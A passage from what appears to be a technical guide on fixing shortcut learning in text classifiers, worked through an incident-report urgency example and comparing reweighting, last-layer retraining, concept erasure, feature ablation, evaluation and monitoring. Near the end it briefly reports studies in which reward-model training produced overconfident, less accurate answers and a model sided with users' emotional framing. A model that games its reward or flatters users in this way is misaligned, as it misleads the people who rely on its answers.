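With λ = 10, overall accuracy was slightly better than with ordinary training, but misleading names still did much of their damage.

IRM may not do as well on the incident reports. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder, so they did not test IRM when training changes the whole network. The whole network may have enough capacity to satisfy the penalty and still keep the shortcut. They also built environments that differed in the way IRM requires, whereas earlier work that used MNLI's natural genres as environments found little benefit. If site history ought to count, IRM could discard a useful score because it is more reliable in some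 regions than others.

### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the network's internal vector h(x) into a score for each label. Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, freezes everything below that layer and fits a new one on balanced data:

minimise over W and b: [sum over balanced examples of loss(W·h(x) + b, y)] + λ‖W‖²

For the incident reports, the balanced data would be 450 reports from each of the four groups. BERT turns each report into a list of 768 numbers, and fitting a logistic regression to 1,800 of these lists takes very little computing. Reports left out of fine-tuning are better for this, because the network may have memorised the others.

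The method can only work if h(x) already contains the evidence from the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) shows how fine-tuning can damage h(x). The study fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews in which "book" went with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. The words whose vectors were closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards.

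On unbiased reviews containing the two words, this RoBERTa was right 53.3% of the time. Refitting its last layer on unbiased data raised that to 88.9%, or 83.1% with a twentieth of the data. A model trained on unbiased data from the start reached 95.6%, so refitting recovered most of the loss. Fine-tuning with a penalty for moving weights far from their pretrained values did slightly better than refitting, at 91.3%, and used no unbiased training data.

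### Erasing the score from the activations

Linear erasure changes h(x) itself. The simplest version takes the average vector for reports with high scores and the average for those with low scores, and removes the direction u that separates them:

h′ = h − (u · (h − μ)) × u

Here u has length 1 and μ is the overall average. Both groups then have the same average, and no linear classifier can use the new vectors to tell the groups apart better than a constant guess. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the vectors by accounting for the correlations between their components. The developer needs each report's score, but not its label. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the score.

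Erasure can easily remove too much. Among the incident reports, 85% of those with high scores are urgent, compared with 6% of those with low scores. The difference between the high-score and low-score averages therefore includes 79% of the difference between urgent and non-urgent reports, and removing it would also remove much of the evidence for urgency. Computing u from equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent reports at each score level, high and low, avoids this particular mistake.

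### Why the best method differs between tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods after their system had found the shortcuts. One task was MNLI, with HANS as the test of word overlap. The other was CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which words for groups of people, such as "Muslim" or "black", go with the label "toxic". These are the results for BERT, averaged over three training runs:

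| Method | CivilComments, worst group | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.8% | No useful gain |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Weighted product of experts | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | No useful gain |

The weighted version gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. It gained 12.6 points on HANS and lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI, but its results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. LEACE lost about 15 points on MNLI. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining raised accuracy in the worst group by 12.9 points and reduced average accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Training twice was impossible there because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for the second round to converge.

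Ravuru and Srivastava think last-layer retraining fails on MNLI because a new last layer can't reweight syntactic patterns that spread across three labels. A network that relies on word overlap may never have learned features for who did what to whom, which would leave a new last layer with nothing better to use. Product of experts trains the whole network, so it can build those features. A toxicity classifier probably does represent insults and threats separately from words for groups, but gives the group words too much weight. Consistent with this, they found that retraining all of BERT on the balanced groups in CivilComments reached only 67.0%, less than retraining the last layer alone.

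But the reversal may depend on how researchers set up the comparison. Korakakis and colleagues also tested both methods with BERT. In their out-of-distribution test for MNLI, last-layer retraining reached 72.3% and product of experts 69.7%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, the two methods performed almost equally well. Neither ranking alone is enough for the developer of the incident classifier to choose a method. Refitting the last layer is quick enough to try first, and if accuracy on conflict cases hardly improves, the network probably hasn't learned much from the text.

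Using a stronger pretrained model doesn't reliably help. With ordinary training, RoBERTa did far better than BERT on HANS (74.5%) but worse on CivilComments (55.7%).

### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Most classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns how probable the text is under each label, and chooses the label with the highest

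P(text given label) × P(label)

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) claims that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts. The idea is appealing because a generative classifier has to model the whole input and can't stop learning once one cue separates the labels.

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) object that most of the evidence comes from images and that earlier comparisons often changed the network's design along with the training objective. They therefore began with two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters), one generative and one discriminative. They trained both on artificial data containing a genuine feature, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, and noise. The generative network did worse than the discriminative one in the worst group, and adding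 noise brought it close to guessing.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite film-review sentences, mostly putting positive ones into Gen Z slang and negative ones into Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training examples followed this pattern, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a generative GPT-2. The paper reports overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, but these figures can't come from the same test as the worst-group figures if that test assigned styles at random. Each group would then hold about a quarter of the examples, so a group at zero would cap overall accuracy at about 75%.

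On CivilComments, pretrained BERT reached 44.8% in the worst group, and the generative GPT-2 reached 32.8%. GPT-2 reached 40.6% when it read the comment first and then predicted the label as the next word. Without pretraining, a version of similar size that also read the comment first reached 54.0%, compared with 42.2% for BERT.

These results are enough to reject the claim that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts in general, but they are weaker evidence that generative training makes shortcuts worse. BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than their objective, and the small generative network may have been handicapped because it modeled each value with a single bell curve, although the shortcut's values within each class came from two. The experiments also don't show how a generative classifier would treat the incident reports. A writing style affects nearly every word whose probability the classifier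 calculates, whereas a risk score affects only a few tokens.

### Naming the intended feature in the prompt

If the classifier is a language model that takes instructions, the developer can tell it what to judge. The study that ranked 37 text features by strength also tested this approach. Each prompt named one of two features that always agreed in the training data, defined both possible answers and told the model to ignore every other property of the text. The study compared these prompts with a neutral prompt of the same form.

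With fine-tuning, naming a feature moved the model towards it in the large majority of 1,326 conditions. Naming usually helped when the feature had been losing, which is when a developer needs the help. Naming some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, moved the model away from them, perhaps because they had little room to gain. In a model with 27 billion parameters, naming worked even for lying, one of the weakest features.

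Probe results hardly changed, even though the instruction came before the passage. The instruction seems to change how a fine-tuned model chooses its answer but to have little effect on how it represents the passage, and a probe uses only that representation.

For the incident reports, the prompt could include the instruction "Judge urgency from the events described, not from the risk score." The developer would use the same wording during and after training. This takes almost no effort, but even if the model relies less on the score, the change may be too small to alter any predictions. Training on the labels also still rewards using the score, regardless of the prompt.

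### Switching off internal features

A person can also inspect what a trained network has learned and switch off the parts that look irrelevant. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, did this with small convolutional networks, an older design whose last layer received just 30 features. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly. Ten crowdworkers judged which label each cloud suggested, and the researchers disabled a feature if the majority disagreed with how the network used it:

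p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f holds the 30 features, and Q is a table of ones with a column of zeros for each disabled feature. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each weight in W by the matching entry in Q. The researchers then retrained the last layer on the original data.

Researchers disabled about 11 features, based on crowdworkers' answers, in a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses. A measure of the gap in false negatives between genders then fell from 0.338 to 0.149. Some of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which mix gender with occupation. When one annotator disabled every feature that prominently involved gender, the gap shrank further and the F1 score fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

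The crowdworkers' choices increased the gender bias of a classifier of abusive language. Stricter choices by one annotator mostly reduced the bias, but they removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered F1 by 4%. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also point out that BERT has 768 features before its last layer, too many to inspect comfortably, and that one feature can respond to several unrelated patterns.

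Sparse autoencoders address the problem of mixed features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each fᵢ is the strength of a feature and dᵢ is its direction. Switching off feature i means subtracting fᵢdᵢ. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to trace which parts of a language model cause a particular behaviour. Their method SHIFT then removes the features that a person considers irrelevant to the task, and they report that this made a classifier generalise better. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells doctors from nurses, where a person might switch off the features that detect feminine pronouns.

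*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared SHIFT with a newer method, CircuitLasso, on biographies using three language models. CircuitLasso matched SHIFT's accuracy in classifying professions and sometimes slightly exceeded it. Its worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of the best competing method that didn't use balanced training data. Both SHIFT and CircuitLasso also have a version that retrains the classifier after the features are removed.

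SHIFT requires no conflict cases for training, only a person who can recognise an irrelevant feature. This would be useful if the risk score agreed with the label in every training report, because reweighting, group DRO and last-layer retraining would then have no conflict cases to balance against the rest. But a model might represent a score through many features for digits and quantities, some of which it also uses to process "88 litres". Deleting the score line is much easier, so switching off features makes more sense for cues that run through the text, such as the writing style of one site.

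### What these methods cost the developer

Group labels take no extra work for the incident reports, but for toxic comments people usually have to mark which groups each comment mentions. In last-layer retraining, the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found automatically worked about as well as hand-made labels, at 71.8% compared with a published 70.1%.

The weight on errors, the step size in group DRO and the penalty in IRM all have to be tuned to the task, and average accuracy is a poor guide for doing so. Even a method that trains without group labels therefore needs some conflict cases for tuning. Accuracy measured on 200 such cases has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points either way, so a small difference between two settings is weak evidence that one is better.

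The loss in accuracy depends on how far the method suppresses the score. A network that ignores the score completely has the same information as the text-only model, which classified 86% of the test reports correctly, so it probably won't do much better. The extra work is easier to justify when the cue can't be deleted or when the score should keep some influence.

Last-layer retraining requires a saved set of activations and an ordinary logistic regression, while product of experts and IRM require changes to the training code. SHIFT requires a sparse autoencoder for the model being debugged and someone who can interpret its features. A developer who can access a model only through a company's standard fine-tuning service may not be able to use any of these methods, but can still change the prompt and the training data.

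## Checking the retrained classifier and choosing between the options

After retraining the incident classifier, the developer must check that it now uses the text and hasn't replaced the score with another shortcut. This takes five tests: accuracy on conflict cases, the paired edits, deleting sections of the text, a fresh sample, and a new search for shortcuts. It makes sense to run them in that order because the early ones cost little and can rule out a bad classifier before anyone pays for more labels.

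### Accuracy on the conflict cases

The developer counts correct answers separately for the 180 conflict cases in the test set and the other 1,820 reports:

| Classifier | Conflict cases right | Other reports right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based rule | 0 (0%) | 1,820 (100%) | 91.0% |
| Original network | 40 (22%) | 1,800 (99%) | 92.0% |
| Half-masked network | 99 (55%) | 1,723 (95%) | 91.1% |
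| Text-only model | 128 (71%) | 1,592 (87%) | 86.0% |

The text-only model's 71% accuracy on the 180 conflict cases has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 180), or about 7 percentage points, so its true accuracy on such cases is probably between 64% and 78%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 880 conflict cases.

The text-only model never receives the score, yet it does 16 points worse on the conflict cases than on the other reports. Unless blind labellers also find the conflict cases harder, the most likely explanation is that the model relies on a proxy for the score, such as the site's name.

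### Repeating the edits

Next, the developer repeats the paired test, which changes the score and the text separately. For the text-only model, changing the score line should flip none of the 500 predictions. A single flip means that the cleaning program isn't removing the score. Replacing the text should flip most of the predictions. A model that is right 86% of the time on both labels flips when it is right about both texts or wrong about both, so it would flip on about 76% of them (0.86² + 0.14²). The original network flipped on only 5% when the text was replaced.

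The score is meant to keep some influence on the half-masked network, so the goal isn't zero flips when the score changes. The developer can compare how often the network's label flips with how often people change their own label when they see the same report with a different score.

The developer then deletes one section of each report at a time, such as the opening, the description of the incident, the action taken or the signature, and records how much the probability of "urgent" changes. Deleting the description should usually change it most. If deleting the signature changes it more, the model may be relying on the writer's job title or site. If deleting the end of a long report leaves the probability exactly the same, the model probably never received that part. Starting from the end is best, because deleting an early section can bring later text within the model's input limit.

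If removing a section barely changes the prediction, that doesn't prove the model ignores the section, since another section may contain the same information. A better check uses urgent reports in which only one passage describes the danger. Removing that passage should change the prediction.

### A fresh sample labelled without the score

The developer has now compared several classifiers on the same test set, and the best one's result is probably partly due to luck. The developer therefore draws 500 recent reports that were not used in training or selection, and has people label them without seeing the score. If a site's history should affect the label, the labellers can see the accident record instead of the score.

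The sample also shows how common conflict cases are now, which affects which classifier is best. If 45 of the 500 are conflict cases, the estimated share is 9%, with a 95% interval of about 6.5 to 11.5%.

### How one repaired shortcut gives way to another

The last test is a new search for shortcuts, because a repair can expose a cue that did little damage before. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with images in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They pasted cars onto backgrounds, added a second object, and trained networks to tell urban cars from country cars. Urban cars usually appeared in places such as alleys with objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars in places such as forest roads with objects such as cows. The background and the added object each matched the label in 95% of the training images.

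The researchers then applied several repairs using labels for the object only. The table gives the resulting accuracies, calculated from the drops they report:

| Training | Overall | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 28.8% |
| Group DRO | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Discarding examples to balance groups | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
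| Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |

All three repairs helped when the object was misleading but hurt when the background was. Discarding examples made the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background 3.9 times as large. Accuracy rose slightly or moderately when both cues were misleading, so a developer who tracked only this worst group would have missed the damage. For the incident reports, this means counting correct answers separately for every combination of the score and a second suspected cue.

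Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a linear model in which each cue adds or subtracts its log-odds. Suppose the text is right 86% of the time, which makes it worth 1.8, and the score is right 91% of the time, which makes it worth 2.3. A third cue, the site's name, is right 88% of the time and worth 2.0. The margin is positive when the model gets a report right:

| | Score still in use | Score removed |
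|---|---|---|
| Only the site name misleads | 1.8 + 2.3 − 2.0 = 2.1 | 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 |
| Score and site name both mislead | 1.8 − 2.3 − 2.0 = −2.5 | 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 |

The weight on the site name hasn't changed. On reports in the first row, the score had outweighed the site name, so removing the score made those correct answers wrong. The worst case improved from −2.5 to −0.2, but its answer is still wrong. The cause was different in Khani and Liang's example, where removing one cue increased the weight on another.

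In Alavi's simulations of this model, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. When half of the training examples were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the old shortcut kept some of its weight. The theory is for linear models, and the deep networks that showed the same pattern classified images rather than text.

Evidence from text is more recent and mostly concerns language models that write answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model and added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, neither of which happened without the penalty. They also surveyed 30 published fixes for such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show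 that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

They prove that testing on a fixed dataset cannot settle this, because training changes which answers the model writes. The proof doesn't apply directly to a classifier, because a classifier doesn't choose the reports it receives. Their advice to test on data from actual use and track several biases at once is still relevant.

*Beacon* (2025) describes a similar "whack-a-mole" effect from prompting. Llama 3.1 8B tended to side with a user's emotional framing, so the researchers told it not to. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.67%, and a new type of error made up 31% of its mistakes. Errors from emotional framing, which the prompt was meant to reduce, roughly doubled from 7.5% to 14.7% of all answers. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how coexisting shortcuts affect one another as an open research question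 for language models.

Edited copies of training examples can also introduce a replacement shortcut. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* warns that this can happen even when editors are told to avoid a known shortcut such as negation.

### Running the new search

The developer can start with the text-only model's 280 errors and look for words, sites and report lengths that are unusually common among them. Counting single words isn't enough. In a dataset of online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the ten words most strongly tied to a label were all insults, and none named any of the eight groups of people that the dataset tracks. Their own search, which lets a language model propose patterns, found six of the eight groups but missed "male" and "female".

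The search should also include fields outside the text. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that checks datasets before training. In health records used to study stigmatising language, clinical specialty carried the highest risk of bias, ahead of patients' sex or race for several tasks. In incident reports, the equivalent fields would be the site, department and form version.

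The developer edits each suspected cue and measures the change in the model's log-odds. Alavi recommends stopping when no edit changes them more than irrelevant edits do. A developer who counts flipped predictions instead may stop searching too early. Suppose the text contributes 1.8 to the log-odds, two remaining cues contribute 1.0 each, and both cues agree with the text in every report the developer edits. Reversing one cue leaves a margin of 1.8 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.8, so no prediction flips. Reversing both gives 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2, and the model is wrong. Measuring the log-odds would have revealed each cue, because reversing either one changes them by 2.0.

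In Alavi's model, the classifier is safe once the text outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, so the developer can remove the strongest ones first and doesn't have to remove them all. If the repair uses edited copies, people should check a sample of them. In one simulation with otherwise perfect data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

### Why overall accuracy must not select the model

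Choosing by overall accuracy would undo the repair, because the original network has the highest, at 92.0%. The text-only model classifies 88 more conflict cases correctly than the original but 208 fewer of the other reports, and overall accuracy counts every report equally. Accuracy on a validation set from the same source would favor the original for the same reason. In the car experiment, ordinary training also had the best overall accuracy in the table and the worst accuracy when both cues were misleading.

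Overall accuracy on the test set is a fair guide only if conflict cases stay at 9% in use and all errors cost the same. The developer can find out what happens at other shares. If c is the share of conflict cases, the three networks' accuracies are:

original: 0.222c + 0.989(1 − c)

half-masked: 0.550c + 0.947(1 − c)

text-only: 0.711c + 0.875(1 − c)

The original and half-masked networks are equally accurate when 0.042(1 − c) = 0.328c, which gives c = 11%. The half-masked network and the text-only model are equally accurate when 0.072(1 − c) = 0.161c, which gives c = 31%. Of these three models, the original is the most accurate when c is below about 11%, the half-masked network when c is between 11% and 31%, and the text-only model when c is above 31%. The score-based rule is more accurate than all three when c is below about 5%.

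| Share of conflict cases | Rule | Original | Half-masked | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| 9% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 91.1% | 86.0% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 83.6% | 86.7% | 84.2% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 68.2% | 78.8% | 80.9% |

These crossing points are approximate. With the other figures unchanged, the upper crossing point would move to about 44% if the text-only model's true accuracy on conflict cases were 64%, and to about 24% if it were 78%. The calculation also assumes that new conflict cases are as hard as the old ones and have the same mix of urgent and non-urgent reports.

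### When a missed emergency costs more than a false alarm

Suppose that missing an urgent report costs ten times as much as a false alarm. With one false alarm as the unit, a classifier's total cost is

false alarms + 10 × missed urgent reports = all errors + 9 × missed urgent reports

The rule makes 90 errors of each kind, for a cost of 990. The counts so far aren't enough to calculate the networks' costs, because they don't separate the two kinds of error. The cost of the text-only model's 280 errors could be anywhere from 280, if all are false alarms, to 2,800, if all are missed emergencies.

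The text-only model makes 120 more errors than the original, so its weighted error total is lower only if it misses at least 14 fewer urgent reports (9 × 14 = 126). The half-masked network makes 18 more errors, so it needs to miss only 3 fewer.

The developer needs each network's errors in the four groups formed by label (urgent or not) and score (high or low) to finish the calculation. The developer also needs each group's share of new reports to predict how often each network will make errors in use.

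Before comparing the networks' average penalties, the developer should reset the probability threshold above which each network labels a text "urgent". If the predicted probability p that a text is urgent is accurate, the average penalty is 10p for labeling it "not urgent" and 1 − p for labeling it "urgent". The threshold should therefore be 1/11, or about 9%, instead of 50%. This will change the error counts and may change which network has the lowest average penalty. The developer should choose the new thresholds on validation data and keep the fresh sample for the final comparison.

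A repair can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. When Ravuru and Srivastava used their automatically found patterns in a product of experts, BERT did better on harmless comments but worse on toxic ones, for each of the eight groups, than it did with patterns from single-word counts.

### Why confidence scores cannot certify the repair

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting n predictions into bins by confidence:

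calibration error = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A classifier can have zero calibration error while using only the risk score. Suppose it answers "urgent" with 85% confidence when the score is 70 or more, and "not urgent" with 93.6% confidence otherwise. Its calibration error is zero because those percentages match the share of each answer it gets right on the test set. Yet it gets every conflict case wrong, with the same confidence as on other cases.

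*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) found real classifiers that had low calibration error but relied heavily on apparent shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned five language models on eight text datasets. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the three tokens with the highest attribution scores were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On a news dataset, 97.2% of BERT's predictions met this definition, and its calibration error was only 0.01. On a hate-speech dataset, 95.4% did, but the calibration error was 0.36.

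They conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the evidence for that is weaker because their definition of a shortcut also includes legitimate words, such as "awesome" in a favourable review. The news and hate-speech results do show that calibration error is a poor indicator of which cues a model uses.

Calibration is still useful for setting a threshold such as 1/11. The developer should also measure calibration on the conflict cases alone, where a classifier that still follows the score will give the wrong label a high probability.

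### What to monitor after release

Measuring the share of conflict cases takes correct labels, so the organisation needs people to label a random sample regularly with the score hidden. With 300 labelled reports a month, a share of 9% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Pooling three months reduces that to about 2. If the share moves past one of the crossing points, a different classifier may be the better choice.

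The organisation can compute a model's **agreement with the old rule** every day, because this needs no labels. On the test set, the text-only model agrees with the rule on 1,644 reports, or 82%. These are the 1,592 ordinary reports it gets right and the 52 conflict cases it gets wrong. The half-masked network agrees on 90% and the original on 97%. If the text-only model's agreement rises towards 97%, staff may have started quoting the score in a form that the cleaning program misses. If conflict cases rose to 20% of reports, its agreement would fall to about 76%. A fall can have other causes, so it would be a reason to label more reports, but not proof that conflict cases had become more common.

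To check whether the older system still computes the score in the same way, the organisation can rescore the same 100 old reports every month, using the same site records. Any difference means the calculation has changed. The organisation should also track the share of scores that are missing and the share that are 70 or more, which was 30% in the test set. A change in the calculation can break the rule and disrupt the half-masked network's answers, but it doesn't affect the text-only model's answers.

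### Choosing between the options

For the incident reports, there is little reason to keep the original network. It is the most accurate only when conflict cases make up between about 5% and 11% of reports, and even there it beats the much simpler rule by less than 2 points. The percentages in this table apply to the running case with equal error costs:

| Option | When to choose it | Main drawback | What to check first |
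|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based rule | The score defines the label, or conflict cases are rare (below about 5%) and mistakes on them are cheap | Gets every conflict case wrong and can't classify a report without a score | The score exists before the decision, and nobody changes it afterwards |
| Text-only model | The score shouldn't count, is often missing or may change, or conflict cases are common (above about 31%) | Loses valid evidence that isn't in the text | The model receives the whole report and doesn't rely on proxies |
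| Changed training data | The score should count without deciding everything, or conflict cases are fairly common (about 11% to 31%) | Needs enough conflict cases or reliable edits, and may leave some of the shortcut in place | New scores change the predictions about as often as they change people's labels |
| Changed training objective | The developer can't delete the cue, as with word overlap between two sentences | Needs access to the training code and careful tuning, and the best method differs between tasks | The gain on conflict cases holds up over several training runs |
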